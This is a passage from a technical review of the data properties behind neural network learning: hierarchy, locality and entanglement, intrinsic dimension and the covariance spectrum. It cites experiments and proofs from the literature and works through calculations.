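The noising experiments provide evidence only about whether a hierarchy is present. They use trained diffusion models and do not compare how well networks learn with and without a hierarchy. The scaling-law studies do predict how fast networks learn, but from correlations and uncertainty. Shortening the context window is an intervention, and it confirmed that much of the benefit of more text comes from using more distant words. However, data with long-range correlations but no hierarchy could produce the same result.

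*How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a diffusion model needs more data to learn the higher levels of a grammar than the lower ones. With a training set of intermediate size, the model produces sequences that are coherent over short stretches but not as a whole. The paper also reports that the outputs of models trained on web text and ImageNet became coherent over longer distances during training. This is consistent with networks learning a hierarchy from the bottom up, but the same pattern would appear if they simply learned strong short-range correlations before weak long-range ones.

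Stronger causal evidence comes from synthetic grammars, where experimenters control the rules. Learning failed when they removed the correlation between the label and the lower levels, and Ren and colleagues proved that it succeeds under suitable conditions when the correlation is present. But the data in both cases came from a tree, and only the correlation varied. To isolate the effect of hierarchy, an experimenter could build two artificial languages with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, only one of them generated by a tree, and train the same network on both. If networks need hidden symbols to make quick use of a longer context, they should follow the predicted scaling law on the tree-generated language and do worse than it predicts on the other.

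## Locality: when nearby parts of the input depend on each other most

Locality means that nearby parts of the input usually depend on each other more than distant ones. The random hierarchy model has this property, but so does a Gaussian random field, which has no tree. Locality is different from local correlation, which concerns whether a small part of the input predicts the label.

A rule can be local without any single bit predicting the label, and vice versa. If the label is the parity of seven neighbouring fair bits, the rule depends on one short stretch of the input, but no single bit predicts the label. If the seven bits are biased and scattered over 128 positions, each slightly predicts the label, but the rule is not local.

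In real image data, shuffling the pixels can separate the effect of locality from that of low-order structure. The same random rearrangement of pixel positions is applied to every image, in training and in testing. Each pixel keeps its correlation with the label, the target keeps its low-order terms, and no information is lost, because the shuffle is reversible. If a network learns less well from the shuffled images, it must have relied on the original arrangement of the pixels.

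### An argument from physics

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue that real data tend to be local because the laws of physics are local. They point out that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, which greatly reduces the number of parameters needed to describe data.

Lin and colleagues use the example of a microphone that records air pressure at $n$ moments. Suppose the logarithm of the probability of a recording $x$ is a quadratic polynomial in the pressures. Such a polynomial generally has $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ coefficients, or 501,501 for 1,000 moments. If only successive moments interact directly, about $3n$ coefficients remain. (Lin and colleagues give $2n$, which seems to leave out one type of term.) If the same rule also applies at all times, three numbers are enough.

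The argument concerns how many parameters a network needs, and Lin and colleagues explicitly set aside whether training can find them. They also warn that locality has to be checked case by case, because an arbitrary transformation of local data generally destroys the locality. They suggest this might happen in some collections of images.

### The data tensor and its entanglement

*What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues, 2023) turned the intuition about locality into a computable condition. Locally connected networks combine nearby features first. They include convolutional networks, recurrent networks, and attention models limited to a short window.

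The theorems cover a simplified version, a binary tree over $N$ features. Each node receives $R$ numbers from each of the two nodes below it, multiplies them in pairs and outputs $R$ weighted sums of the products, where $R$ is the network's width. Furman and colleagues studied parity with the same family of models, tree tensor networks.

Each feature enters the network as a short vector $\mathbf{x}^{(n)}$. The data tensor is the average

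$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\;\mathbf{x}^{(1)} \otimes \mathbf{x}^{(2)} \otimes \cdots \otimes \mathbf{x}^{(N)}\big],$$

where $\otimes$ means taking every product that uses one entry from each vector. If each bit $x_n$ is encoded as the vector $(1, x_n)$, these products are the parities of all subsets of the bits. The data tensor then lists the label's correlation with every parity. For two bits it is the table

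$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[y] & \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] \\ \mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] & \mathbb{E}[y\,x_1x_2] \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network's weights define a tensor $\mathcal{W}$ of the same shape as $\mathcal{D}$, and its output is the inner product of $\mathcal{W}$ with the products of the features. With the hinge loss and outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the average loss is $1 - \langle \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{W}\rangle$, so the best $\mathcal{W}$ of a given length points in the same direction as $\mathcal{D}$. Alexander and colleagues scale both tensors to length one and define the network's suboptimality as the smallest distance it can achieve between them.

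How close a network can get depends on the entanglement, a measure borrowed from quantum physics. Split the features into a group $K$ and the rest, and write $\mathcal{D}$ as a matrix with one row for each combination of entries from $K$ and one column for each combination from the rest. If its singular values are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, the entanglement is

$$QE(\mathcal{D};K) = -\sum_d \rho_d \ln \rho_d, \qquad \rho_d = \frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sum_{d'}\sigma_{d'}^2}.$$

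The entanglement is zero if the matrix is a single column times a single row, and $\ln m$ if building the matrix takes a sum of $m$ equally strong products of this kind. If the two groups are independent once the label is known, the entanglement is at most $\ln 2$.

Only some of the possible splits matter for the tree. Alexander and colleagues call these canonical partitions. Each one separates a block of the input from everything outside it so that the two can be compared. The blocks are halves of the input, then quarters, eighths and so on down to single features.

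### Both directions of the theorem

Let $D_K$ be the number of rows or columns of the matrix, whichever is smaller. If the suboptimality is at most $\epsilon$, with $\epsilon \le 1/4$, then every canonical partition satisfies

$$QE(\mathcal{D};K) \le \ln R + 2\epsilon \ln D_K + 2\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

Conversely, the suboptimality is at most $\epsilon$ if every canonical partition satisfies

$$QE(\mathcal{D};K) \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{8N-12}\,\ln R.$$

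Low entanglement is in this sense both necessary and sufficient, but the two bounds are far apart. For 128 bits, a width of 1,000 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the necessary condition allows an entanglement of up to 16.7 between the two halves of the input, while the sufficient condition requires less than 0.00007. The theorem does not settle cases between the two bounds. It still rules out most conceivable data, because a randomly chosen tensor of this size has an expected entanglement of at least 43 between the halves.

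Alexander and colleagues prove that no condition on entanglement alone can close the gap, because a tensor can have very low entanglement and still contain a huge number of small components. The singular values give a sharper test. If all but the largest $R$ are negligible in every canonical partition, a network of width $R$ is enough.

### Does the second half repeat the first?

Two examples show what the theorem covers. Neither appears in the paper, but both follow from its definitions by direct calculation.

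In the first, the input has $N$ bits, and the label is $+1$ if the second half repeats the first exactly. Both labels are equally common. In positive examples the first half $a$ is uniformly random and the second half $b$ equals it. In negative examples, all pairs of different halves are equally likely. Each half can take $M = 2^{N/2}$ values. For subsets $S$ and $T$ of the positions in a half,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\chi_S(a)\,\chi_T(b)\,] = \begin{cases} \dfrac{M}{2(M-1)} & \text{if } S = T \text{ and } S \text{ is not empty} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

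The matrix for the split down the middle is therefore diagonal, with $M-1$ equal nonzero entries. The entanglement is $\ln(M-1)$, or about $(N/2)\ln 2$. For 128 bits, this is 44.4, close to the maximum. Even for $\epsilon = 1/4$, the necessary condition requires a width of about a billion.

Now interleave the halves, so that the order is $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$ and so on. The information is the same, but matching bits are next to each other. Used as a classifier, the data tensor is proportional to

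$$\prod_{i=1}^{N/2}(1 + a_ib_i) \;-\; 1,$$

which equals $M-1$ if the halves match and $-1$ if they do not. This is a difference of two products, and any block of complete pairs contributes one factor to each. The corresponding matrix therefore has at most two nonzero singular values. So does the matrix for a single bit, because it has only two rows. The entanglement is at most $\ln 2$ in every canonical partition, and a network of width two can represent the tensor exactly. For single bits it comes very close to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, about 10,000 times the sufficient threshold calculated above, so that threshold can be extremely pessimistic.

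The same example shows that suboptimality is not an error rate. Read each half as a binary number, $v(a)$ and $v(b)$. The expression

$$\tfrac12 - \big(v(a) - v(b)\big)^2$$

is positive exactly when the halves match. A tree of width three can compute it with the halves in their original order, because each node only has to pass on the constant one, its block's contribution to the number and the square of that contribution. This narrow network gets every label right, although by the theorem it must be far from the data tensor. Suboptimality depends on how large the correct outputs are on average relative to the size of the weights, and the share of correct signs can be perfect without it being low. Gradient descent seems unlikely to find this solution, since its outputs for 128 bits range from $1/2$ to about $-10^{38}$.

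### Parity has no entanglement at all

The second example is a parity on uniform bits. The label is uncorrelated with every other parity, so the data tensor has a single nonzero entry. Its entanglement is zero under every partition, wherever the relevant bits are, and a network of width one can represent the parity. But Furman and colleagues found that gradient descent cannot efficiently train such a network to learn a long parity, so low entanglement is not sufficient for gradient-based learning. When Alexander and colleagues write that a network is capable of accurate prediction if and only if entanglement is low, they mean that suitable weights exist.

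Parity also exposes a problem with measurement. In practice, researchers have to estimate entanglement from a sample. Alexander and colleagues prove that the estimated tensor, scaled to length one, is within $\gamma$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\|\mathcal{D}\|^2\,\gamma^2}.$$

The bound requires feature vectors of length at most one, so the encoding becomes $(1,x_n)/\sqrt{2}$. For a parity, $\|\mathcal{D}\|^2$ is then $2^{-N}$, and the bound is of order $2^N$ examples, which is more than $10^{38}$ for 128 bits.

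A smaller sample would give the wrong answer. The scaled vectors for two bits have an inner product of one if the bits agree and zero if they differ, so the vectors for two different half-strings are always perpendicular. In a sample of 10,000 strings in which no half occurs twice, the estimated entanglement across the middle is therefore exactly $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, whatever the labels are, even though the true value for a parity is zero. The estimate is more informative for sounds and images, where an encoding can give similar values similar vectors.

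### Shuffling sounds and photographs

Alexander and colleagues tested their theory on Speech Commands, a collection of short recordings of single words. The networks had to distinguish "yes" from other words, using 4,096 sound values per recording. The researchers swapped the positions of randomly chosen pairs of values, up to 4,000 times, and applied the same swaps to every recording. As the number of swaps grew, the average entanglement rose, and the accuracy of a convolutional network, a recurrent network called S4 and a local attention model fell substantially. Three convolutional networks trained to recognise aeroplanes in greyscale CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern.

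Each entanglement estimate used batches of 500 examples, so it cannot exceed $\ln 500 \approx 6.2$. The swaps also change two things at once, since they raise the entanglement and destroy a regularity that convolutional networks exploit, namely that a sound keeps its form when it occurs slightly later.

Deza, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchically Local Tasks and Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared a 121-layer convolutional network with a fully connected network that had one hidden layer of 10,000 units. They trained and tested each network on intact images and on images with scrambled pixels.

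| Task, ten classes | Network | Intact | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | Convolutional | 86.2% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | Fully connected | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| Scenes, such as kitchens and bridges | Convolutional | 61.9% | 40.1% |
| Scenes, such as kitchens and bridges | Fully connected | 44.8% | 45.4% |

Scrambling removed the convolutional network's entire advantage. It hardly affected the fully connected network, as expected, because its random initial weights treat all pixels alike. Scrambling made no significant difference to either network when they only had to estimate the average brightness of the three colour channels.

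Even on scrambled images, both networks did far better than the 10% expected from guessing, so networks can learn something useful from photographs without locality in the arrangement of pixels. Locality accounts for much of the difference between moderate and good accuracy, but only in networks designed to use it.

### Recovering a useful order

If a bad arrangement of features harms learning, a better one should help, so Alexander and colleagues looked for an order with low entanglement. Because searching for it directly would take too long, they used a simpler measure, the sum of the absolute correlations between features on opposite sides of a split. This sum had a correlation of 0.974 with entanglement across the swapped versions of the audio data. Their algorithm divides the features into two equal groups with as little correlation between them as possible, then divides each group the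 same way until each contains a single feature.

The algorithm does not use the labels. In the repeated-half example, each bit has a correlation of about 0.5 with its counterpart and almost none with any other bit, so an ideal run would put matching bits side by side. For a parity on fair bits, all pairwise correlations are zero, so the algorithm has no basis for rearranging the bits.

| Data | Network | Original order | Shuffled | Rearranged |
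|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 2,048 values | Convolutional | 59.8% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| Speech, 2,048 values | S4 | 69.6% | 9.4% | 30.1% |
| Speech, 2,048 values | Local attention | 48.1% | 7.8% | 12.9% |
| Speech, 50,000 values | Convolutional | not reported | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| Speech, 50,000 values | S4 | not reported | 18.2% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | not reported | 35.1% | 38.2% |

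These tests used all the words or image classes instead of two. The recovery was partial for the shorter recordings. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the rest of the loss comes from properties outside their theory, such as the benefit of recognising a sound wherever it occurs. The gains were much larger for recordings with 50,000 values. These were stretched from 16,000 values, so neighbouring values are nearly equal, which probably makes the neighbours easier to find. That experiment also used more recordings. The gain on images was only about three points.

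Rearranging the columns also helped with tables of measurements, whose columns have no natural order. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 82.5% to 91.2%. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that does not use column order, reached 96%.

### Patterns that fully connected networks miss

These experiments measure accuracy after training but don't show why a local network learns more easily. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) proved that locality can determine whether learning is feasible. Each target in the paper can be any function of $k$ consecutive bits at an unknown position.

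Suppose the input has 128 bits and the label depends on a pattern of seven consecutive bits. A convolutional network with one hidden layer applies each of its filters to every stretch of seven bits. In the proof, the filter weights start at random values of $\pm 1/7$, and each unit subtracts $6/7$ from its weighted sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. If the bits match the signs of the weights, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs $1/7$. A single mismatch lowers the sum to $5/7$, so the unit outputs zero. Each filter therefore detects one of the 128 possible patterns, and about 9,700 random filters are enough to cover all of them with 99% probability. The label is then a weighted sum of the unit outputs at the right position, which gradient descent can learn reliably.

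The proof holds for any input distribution. The number of units and steps grows polynomially with $n$ and $2^k$, so learning is feasible when $k$ is at most proportional to $\log n$. A pattern of 50 bits would have about $10^{15}$ possible values, and locality would no longer be enough.

In the other half of the result, the label is the parity of the seven consecutive bits, and the inputs are uniform. A fully connected network starts with weights that favour no position over another, so the parity of consecutive bits is as hard for it to learn as the parity of scattered ones. There are about 95 billion ways to choose seven bits out of 128, but the convolutional network has to distinguish only the 122 in which the bits are consecutive.

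The argument that explains the failure on parities in general also implies that the initial gradient for each relevant weight in the fully connected network is typically at most about 1/72,000. If $k$ grows in proportion to $\log n$, this gradient becomes smaller than any polynomial in $1/n$, unless the network is impractically large. The theorem covers only the start of training, but with gradients this small, a little noise is enough to prevent initial progress.

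None of the seven bits correlates with this label on its own, but the convolutional network succeeds because one of its windows contains all seven. Whether small parts of the input predict the label therefore depends on the size of the network's windows.

The proof also works for locally connected networks that have different filters at each position, so the advantage here doesn't come from reusing weights. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz confirmed this with sequences of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the sum of the three middle digits was odd or even. Convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length tested, while a fully connected network did no better than chance with 19 digits. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did better on short sequences, and all three did poorly on long ones.

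Favero analysed how convolutional networks of infinite width learn natural-looking targets that vary smoothly, and found that if the target is local, the networks adapt to its spatial scale. This lets them avoid the curse of dimensionality, the very rapid growth in the number of examples that learning usually requires as inputs get larger.

Training could in principle make a fully connected network local by setting its long-range weights to zero. Deza and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment. They gave a fully connected network the weights of a convolutional one, added about 4,100 random long-range connections to the 72,900 in the first layer, and allowed only these weights to change. The added connections grew stronger throughout training, so gradient descent did not remove them even when it started close to a solution with only local connections.

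### Attention without built-in neighbourhoods

Transformers have weakened the case for building locality into a network. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and its attention layers let every patch draw on every other from the start. The patches are the main way locality is still built in. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed them in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* by treating each pixel as a separate unit. Their network also had to learn a representation of each position from scratch, so it started with no information about which pixels were neighbours.

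| Data | Model size | 2×2 patches | Single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny | 83.6% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet, reduced resolution | Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, reduced resolution | Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The networks without built-in locality were slightly better in every case. The comparison favours them somewhat, because using single pixels makes the sequence four times as long, so the network does more computation per image. When the sequence length was fixed, the single-pixel version was the worst because it could process only tiny images. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, replacing 16-by-16 patches with single pixels multiplies the number of comparisons between units by about 65,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore still consider locality very useful in practice, though not necessary.

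Their network still assumes that every pixel can be processed with the same weights. Shuffling the pixels before cutting the image into patches breaks both locality and the benefit of shared weights, and after trying this, they concluded that removing both is not yet feasible.

Local methods also remain useful for generating images. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) cites the practical success of diffusion models that remove noise from each region using only its surroundings. The best networks for text are typically not local. Alexander and colleagues do not determine which groupings of words, if any, have low entanglement.

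The success of the pixel transformer does not show that locality in the data is irrelevant. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way should make no difference to this network, because it starts without any information about positions. But after the shuffle, each pixel still depends most strongly on the same few others, and the network can learn from examples which ones they are. A convolutional network has this information built in, as long as the pixels are in their usual places. To test whether transformers need these dependences at all, an experiment would have to weaken them rather than just move the pixels.

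## Low intrinsic dimension: data near a thin surface

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way destroys locality but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. The shuffle therefore preserves the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near a typical point. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) call low intrinsic dimension the most plausible explanation for the success of machine learning on inputs made up of many values.

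For example, one small benchmark contains 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position and the lighting vary, and three numbers describe both. The pictures should therefore lie on a three-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space.

### The manifold hypothesis

A $d$-dimensional manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface on which $d$ coordinates are enough to describe the neighbourhood of any point. The surface of a ball, for example, is two-dimensional, although it sits in three-dimensional space. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, state the manifold hypothesis as follows. The input $X$ has $p$ values, and there is a manifold $M$ of dimension $d < p$ such that

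$$\mathbb{P}(X \in M) = 1.$$

Real images contain noise, so researchers usually assume only that the data lie near $M$. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) bases its theory on such a surface and calls the surface's low dimension "an empirical and conjectural premise".

A more general definition counts neighbours. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random input falls within distance $r$ of $x$. On a $d$-dimensional surface, this probability grows as $r^d$ when $r$ is small, so the dimension at $x$ is

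$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

For digital images, this limit is strictly zero, because pixels take whole-number values and the possible images are therefore isolated points. Any useful measurement has to use larger distances, and the measured dimension may depend on which distances are used.

### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

The most common estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel published in 2004, works as follows. Pick an image $x$ and find its distances $T_1 \le \dots \le T_k$ to the $k$ nearest other images. If the images are spread evenly over a nearly flat $d$-dimensional surface, the logarithm of $T_k/T_j$ averages $1/d$ over the closer neighbours. The estimate is therefore the inverse of the average logarithm:

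$$\hat{d}(x) = \frac{k-1}{\ln(T_k/T_1) + \ln(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \ln(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

If an image's three nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 5 and 10, the estimated dimension is about 0.9, while distances of 8, 9 and 10 give about 6. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so most of the neighbours inside it are there too. To get one number for a dataset, researchers average the logarithms of the distance ratios over many images before taking the inverse.

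The estimator tends to underestimate high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving the radius of a ball leaves about a millionth of its volume, so a sample of practical size has few truly close neighbours. The neighbourhood then covers so much of the surface that the assumptions of flatness and even spread fail. With 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained an average estimate of 13.5. Noise raises the estimate because it moves points off the surface in every direction. A larger neighbourhood reduces the influence of noise but makes curvature matter more.

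Pope, Zhu and colleagues applied this estimator to standard image datasets in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). The ranges cover neighbourhoods of 3 to 20 images.

| Data | Values per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

To check the estimator, Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a photograph. Setting all but $d$ of these numbers to zero limits the images to at most $d$ dimensions. With 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs and neighbourhoods of 20, the estimates were 19 for $d=16$, 28 for $d=32$, 32 for $d=64$ and 31 for $d=128$, so they did not distinguish 64 from 128. They also added noise with 2,560 independent components to CIFAR-10 and obtained estimates of only 136 to 197, so the values in the table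 are probably too low as well.

### Higher estimates, and several surfaces

Newer methods estimate the dimension with a diffusion model. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, make many slightly noisy copies of an image and use the model to compute the direction in which probability rises fastest from each copy. Close to the surface, that direction points straight back to it. Together, these directions span the space perpendicular to the surface, and subtracting the dimension of that space from the number of pixels gives the dimension of the surface. In a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 for a sphere of dimension 10 and 51 for one of dimension 50.

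On handwritten digits, the results differ widely from those of the older methods. For the digit 1 alone, estimates range from 9 to 85.

| Method | Estimated dimension of the digit 1 |
|---|---|
| Levina and Bickel's estimator | 9 |
| Ratio of the two nearest distances | 13 |
| Diffusion model | 66 |
| Local directions of variance, corrected for curvature | 85 |

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that the last method is inaccurate because the images vary only slightly in many directions. Whether such directions should count is partly a matter of definition, since a dimension is a single number and doesn't measure the variance in each direction. Diffusion estimates also disagree. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a dimension of 152 for the digit 9, while Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold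 Hypothesis*, got 104 with a closely related method. Imperfect training is one possible source of error. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) proves that, for a related method, the model's loss cannot fall below the true dimension, so a model that has not learned perfectly gives too high a value.

Biased estimates of intrinsic dimension can also rank datasets incorrectly. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that this can happen with the features inside a network. The usual layers limit how far apart they can move two nearby points, and a map with this limit cannot increase the intrinsic dimension. Yet most studies report estimates that rise in the early layers. The theorem concerns infinitely small distances, so the estimates may still describe a real property of the features at larger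 distances, but they do not track the intrinsic dimension as defined above.

Brown and colleagues proposed that images lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions rather than on a single one. A generator that continuously transforms a connected cloud of noise cannot produce disconnected sets, so they compared one generator for a whole dataset with separate generators for each class, using the same total computation. Separate generators lowered a standard image-quality score, where lower is better, from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the images into random groups instead of classes made both scores worse. These results support separate manifolds, although one class may be easier to generate than ten even if the classes touch.

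Estimated dimensions also varied between classes in most of the datasets. They may also vary within a class, which a union of manifolds, each with a single fixed dimension, does not allow for. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found that the dimension around an image depends strongly on its content. They regard this as evidence against the usual assumption of a low-dimensional manifold.

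### Changing the dimension changes learning

Pope and colleagues also used BigGAN to vary the dimension of the data in a learning experiment. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, and shrank them all to 32 by 32 pixels. They trained an 18-layer convolutional network on samples of increasing size until it fitted each sample, then tested it on 1,700 other pictures. The more free numbers the pictures had, the more examples the network needed to reach a given error. When they kept 128 free numbers and varied the width of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels, the number of examples needed hardly changed.

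*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) reports the same ordering in a similar experiment with diffusion models. Models trained on 1,000 to 10,000 generated images produced better pictures when the training images were generated by varying 10 numbers than when they were generated by varying 100, and the gap widened slightly with more data.

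These experiments are among the few that change a proposed property of realistic images and then measure learning. But setting some of BigGAN's inputs to zero also makes the images less varied and may make the breeds easier to tell apart. Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, so the test of image size was an easy one.

The relation between dimension and difficulty of learning is weaker on real datasets. Pope and colleagues found that tasks with higher estimated dimension mostly needed more examples, but some of the learning curves crossed when there were few examples. Brown and colleagues measured a correlation of only −0.24 to −0.27 between the dimension of each CIFAR-100 class and a network's accuracy on it. Low dimension inside a network doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Oh and colleagues found that their networks for infrared images had lower-dimensional features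 than their networks for colour images but performed worse.

### Why 26 dimensions are still too many

Suppose a learner gives each new input the label of its nearest training example. To bring an example within distance $\varepsilon$ of almost every point on a $d$-dimensional surface of volume $V$, it needs roughly $V/\varepsilon^d$ examples. With $N$ examples, the typical distance is therefore proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the target changes at a limited rate, the error shrinks at the same rate:

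$$\text{error} \sim N^{-1/d}.$$

Halving the error then takes $2^d$ times as many examples. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is about $10^{925}$. With an intrinsic dimension of 26, the highest CIFAR-10 estimate in the table, it falls to about 67 million, which still makes learning infeasible. Going from one example to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would reduce the error by only a third, whereas the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues reduced it from 90% for guessing to about 14%. If the true dimension is higher than 26, the gap between the predicted and actual reduction is even larger.

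Low dimension must therefore be combined with another property, and smoothness is one candidate. If the target has $s$ bounded derivatives, the standard rate improves to $N^{-s/d}$, and halving the error takes $2^{d/s}$ times as many examples. For $d = 26$, two derivatives reduce this factor to 8,192, and 13 derivatives reduce it to four.

Separation between classes could also help. If images of different classes are always at least a distance $g$ apart, the nearest-neighbour rule makes no mistakes once every image has a training example closer than $g$. This takes about $V/g^d$ examples, which is feasible if the gap is wide compared with the spread of the images. Brown and colleagues give some evidence that the classes are separate, but they did not measure the size of the gap, which determines how many examples are needed.

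### A one-dimensional curve that defeats gradient descent

Kiani and colleagues proved that low dimension and limited curvature are not enough to make learning feasible. They measure curvature by the reach, which is the largest distance $D$ such that every point closer than $D$ to the surface has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has reach 5. A small reach means the surface bends sharply somewhere or comes close to itself.

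Their hard example is a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is one. It winds through a cube with $n$ coordinates and passes near an exponential number of corners in the order of a Gray code, which changes one bit at a time. For three bits, the order is

$$000,\ 001,\ 011,\ 010,\ 110,\ 111,\ 101,\ 100.$$

If the label is the parity of all the bits, it flips at every step along the curve. The label depends on a single number, the position along the curve, but it flips exponentially many times. A sample spread evenly along the curve looks almost like uniform random bits, so parity is still hard to learn for the usual reason.

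The theorem allows the reach to grow as $n^\alpha$ for any $\alpha < 1/2$. A statistical query algorithm with tolerance $\tau$ then needs at least on the order of

$$\tau^2\,2^{\,n^{c}}$$

queries, for some constant $c > 0$, to learn ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a width proportional to $n$. This includes gradient descent with noisy gradients. Under a cryptographic assumption, Kiani and colleagues extend the result to all efficient algorithms.

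The curve is hard because it is so long. If a manifold has fixed dimension and a polynomial number of examples is enough to cover it, Kiani and colleagues prove that networks of constant depth with bounded weights are learnable. They give two geometric conditions that ensure this:

- The Ricci curvature, which describes how quickly volume grows around a point, is everywhere above a fixed positive value. This limits the manifold's diameter, as on a sphere.
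- The reach grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, the length of the cube's diagonal. The surface then bends too gently to fold back on itself many times inside the cube, and its volume is at most polynomial.

They leave open the case in which the reach grows exactly as $\sqrt{n}$.

The positive result does not explain why gradient descent works. Its algorithm copies labels from nearby examples, and the guarantee is polynomial only because $d$ is fixed. With $n = 3{,}072$ input values and $d = 26$, covering the surface to a precision of $1/n$ would take about $10^{90}$ examples.

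Experiments with gradient-based training agreed with the theory. On a ten-dimensional sphere, networks reached low test error with 1,000 examples, no matter how many coordinates the surrounding space had. The targets came from a family that is hard to learn when the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers. On the winding curve with parity labels, networks learned only when the surrounding space had few coordinates, even with fresh examples at every training step, and adding layers did not help.

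Kiani and colleagues place real images between these cases. They used a diffusion model to estimate dimensions of 66 to 120 for the ten MNIST digits and 125 to 596 for the classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures with 784 pixels each. They call data with such varied dimensions "potentially learnable", because neither theorem clearly applies. The variation alone does not rule out their positive result, which also covers a moderate number of separate surfaces. But 596 is not low compared with 784, and the theorems depend at least as much on volume, which these estimates do not include. Kiani and colleagues cite some evidence that the volume of real image manifolds may be too large for the positive result to apply.

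### The dimension of the inputs and the directions that matter

The dimension of the inputs depends only on the input distribution, while the number of directions that affect the label also depends on the target. The two are easy to confuse, but either can be large when the other is small.

| Inputs | Label | Gradient-based learning |
|---|---|---|
| Winding curve of dimension one | Parity of many coordinates | Fails |
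| 1,000 independent Gaussian numbers | Increasing function of one direction | Succeeds |
| All strings of 16 symbols | Random grammar that uses every position | Succeeds |
| All strings of 128 bits | Parity of many bits | Fails |

The Gaussian inputs and the grammar show that learning can succeed without low-dimensional inputs.

Changes in lighting, pose and background add to the intrinsic dimension of photographs, but many of them leave the label the same. A network that learns to ignore those changes has a simpler problem to solve than the dimension of the images suggests. This may be one reason dimension predicts so little of the difference in accuracy between classes. Counting only the directions that affect the label would be more informative, but it requires knowing how the label depends on the image, which is what the network has to learn.

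## The covariance spectrum: labels that follow the directions of large variance

The covariance spectrum measures how much data vary in each direction, whereas intrinsic dimension only counts the directions. The first principal direction is the one in which the inputs vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The spectrum is the list of variances $\gamma_1 \ge \gamma_2 \ge \dots$ along these directions. For 128 independent fair bits, the spectrum is flat because the variance is the same in every direction.

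The spectrum of photographs is very uneven. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so most of the variance comes from broad areas of light and dark, and little from fine detail. The variance falls roughly as a power of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. The power is usually close to two, so a pattern with twice as many cycles has about a quarter of the variance. The number of patterns with frequency up to $f$ grows as $f^2$, so the variance along the $j$-th principal direction falls roughly as $1/j$.

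One way to summarise the unevenness is the effective dimension

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \gamma_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \gamma_i^2},$$

which equals the number of directions if all variances are equal and one if a single direction has all the variance. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, report an effective dimension of about 9 for CIFAR-5m, a collection of over five million artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values.

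An uneven spectrum can make learning easier if the label depends mainly on the directions of large variance. Kernel regression theory makes this precise.

### Kernel regression as a model of wide networks

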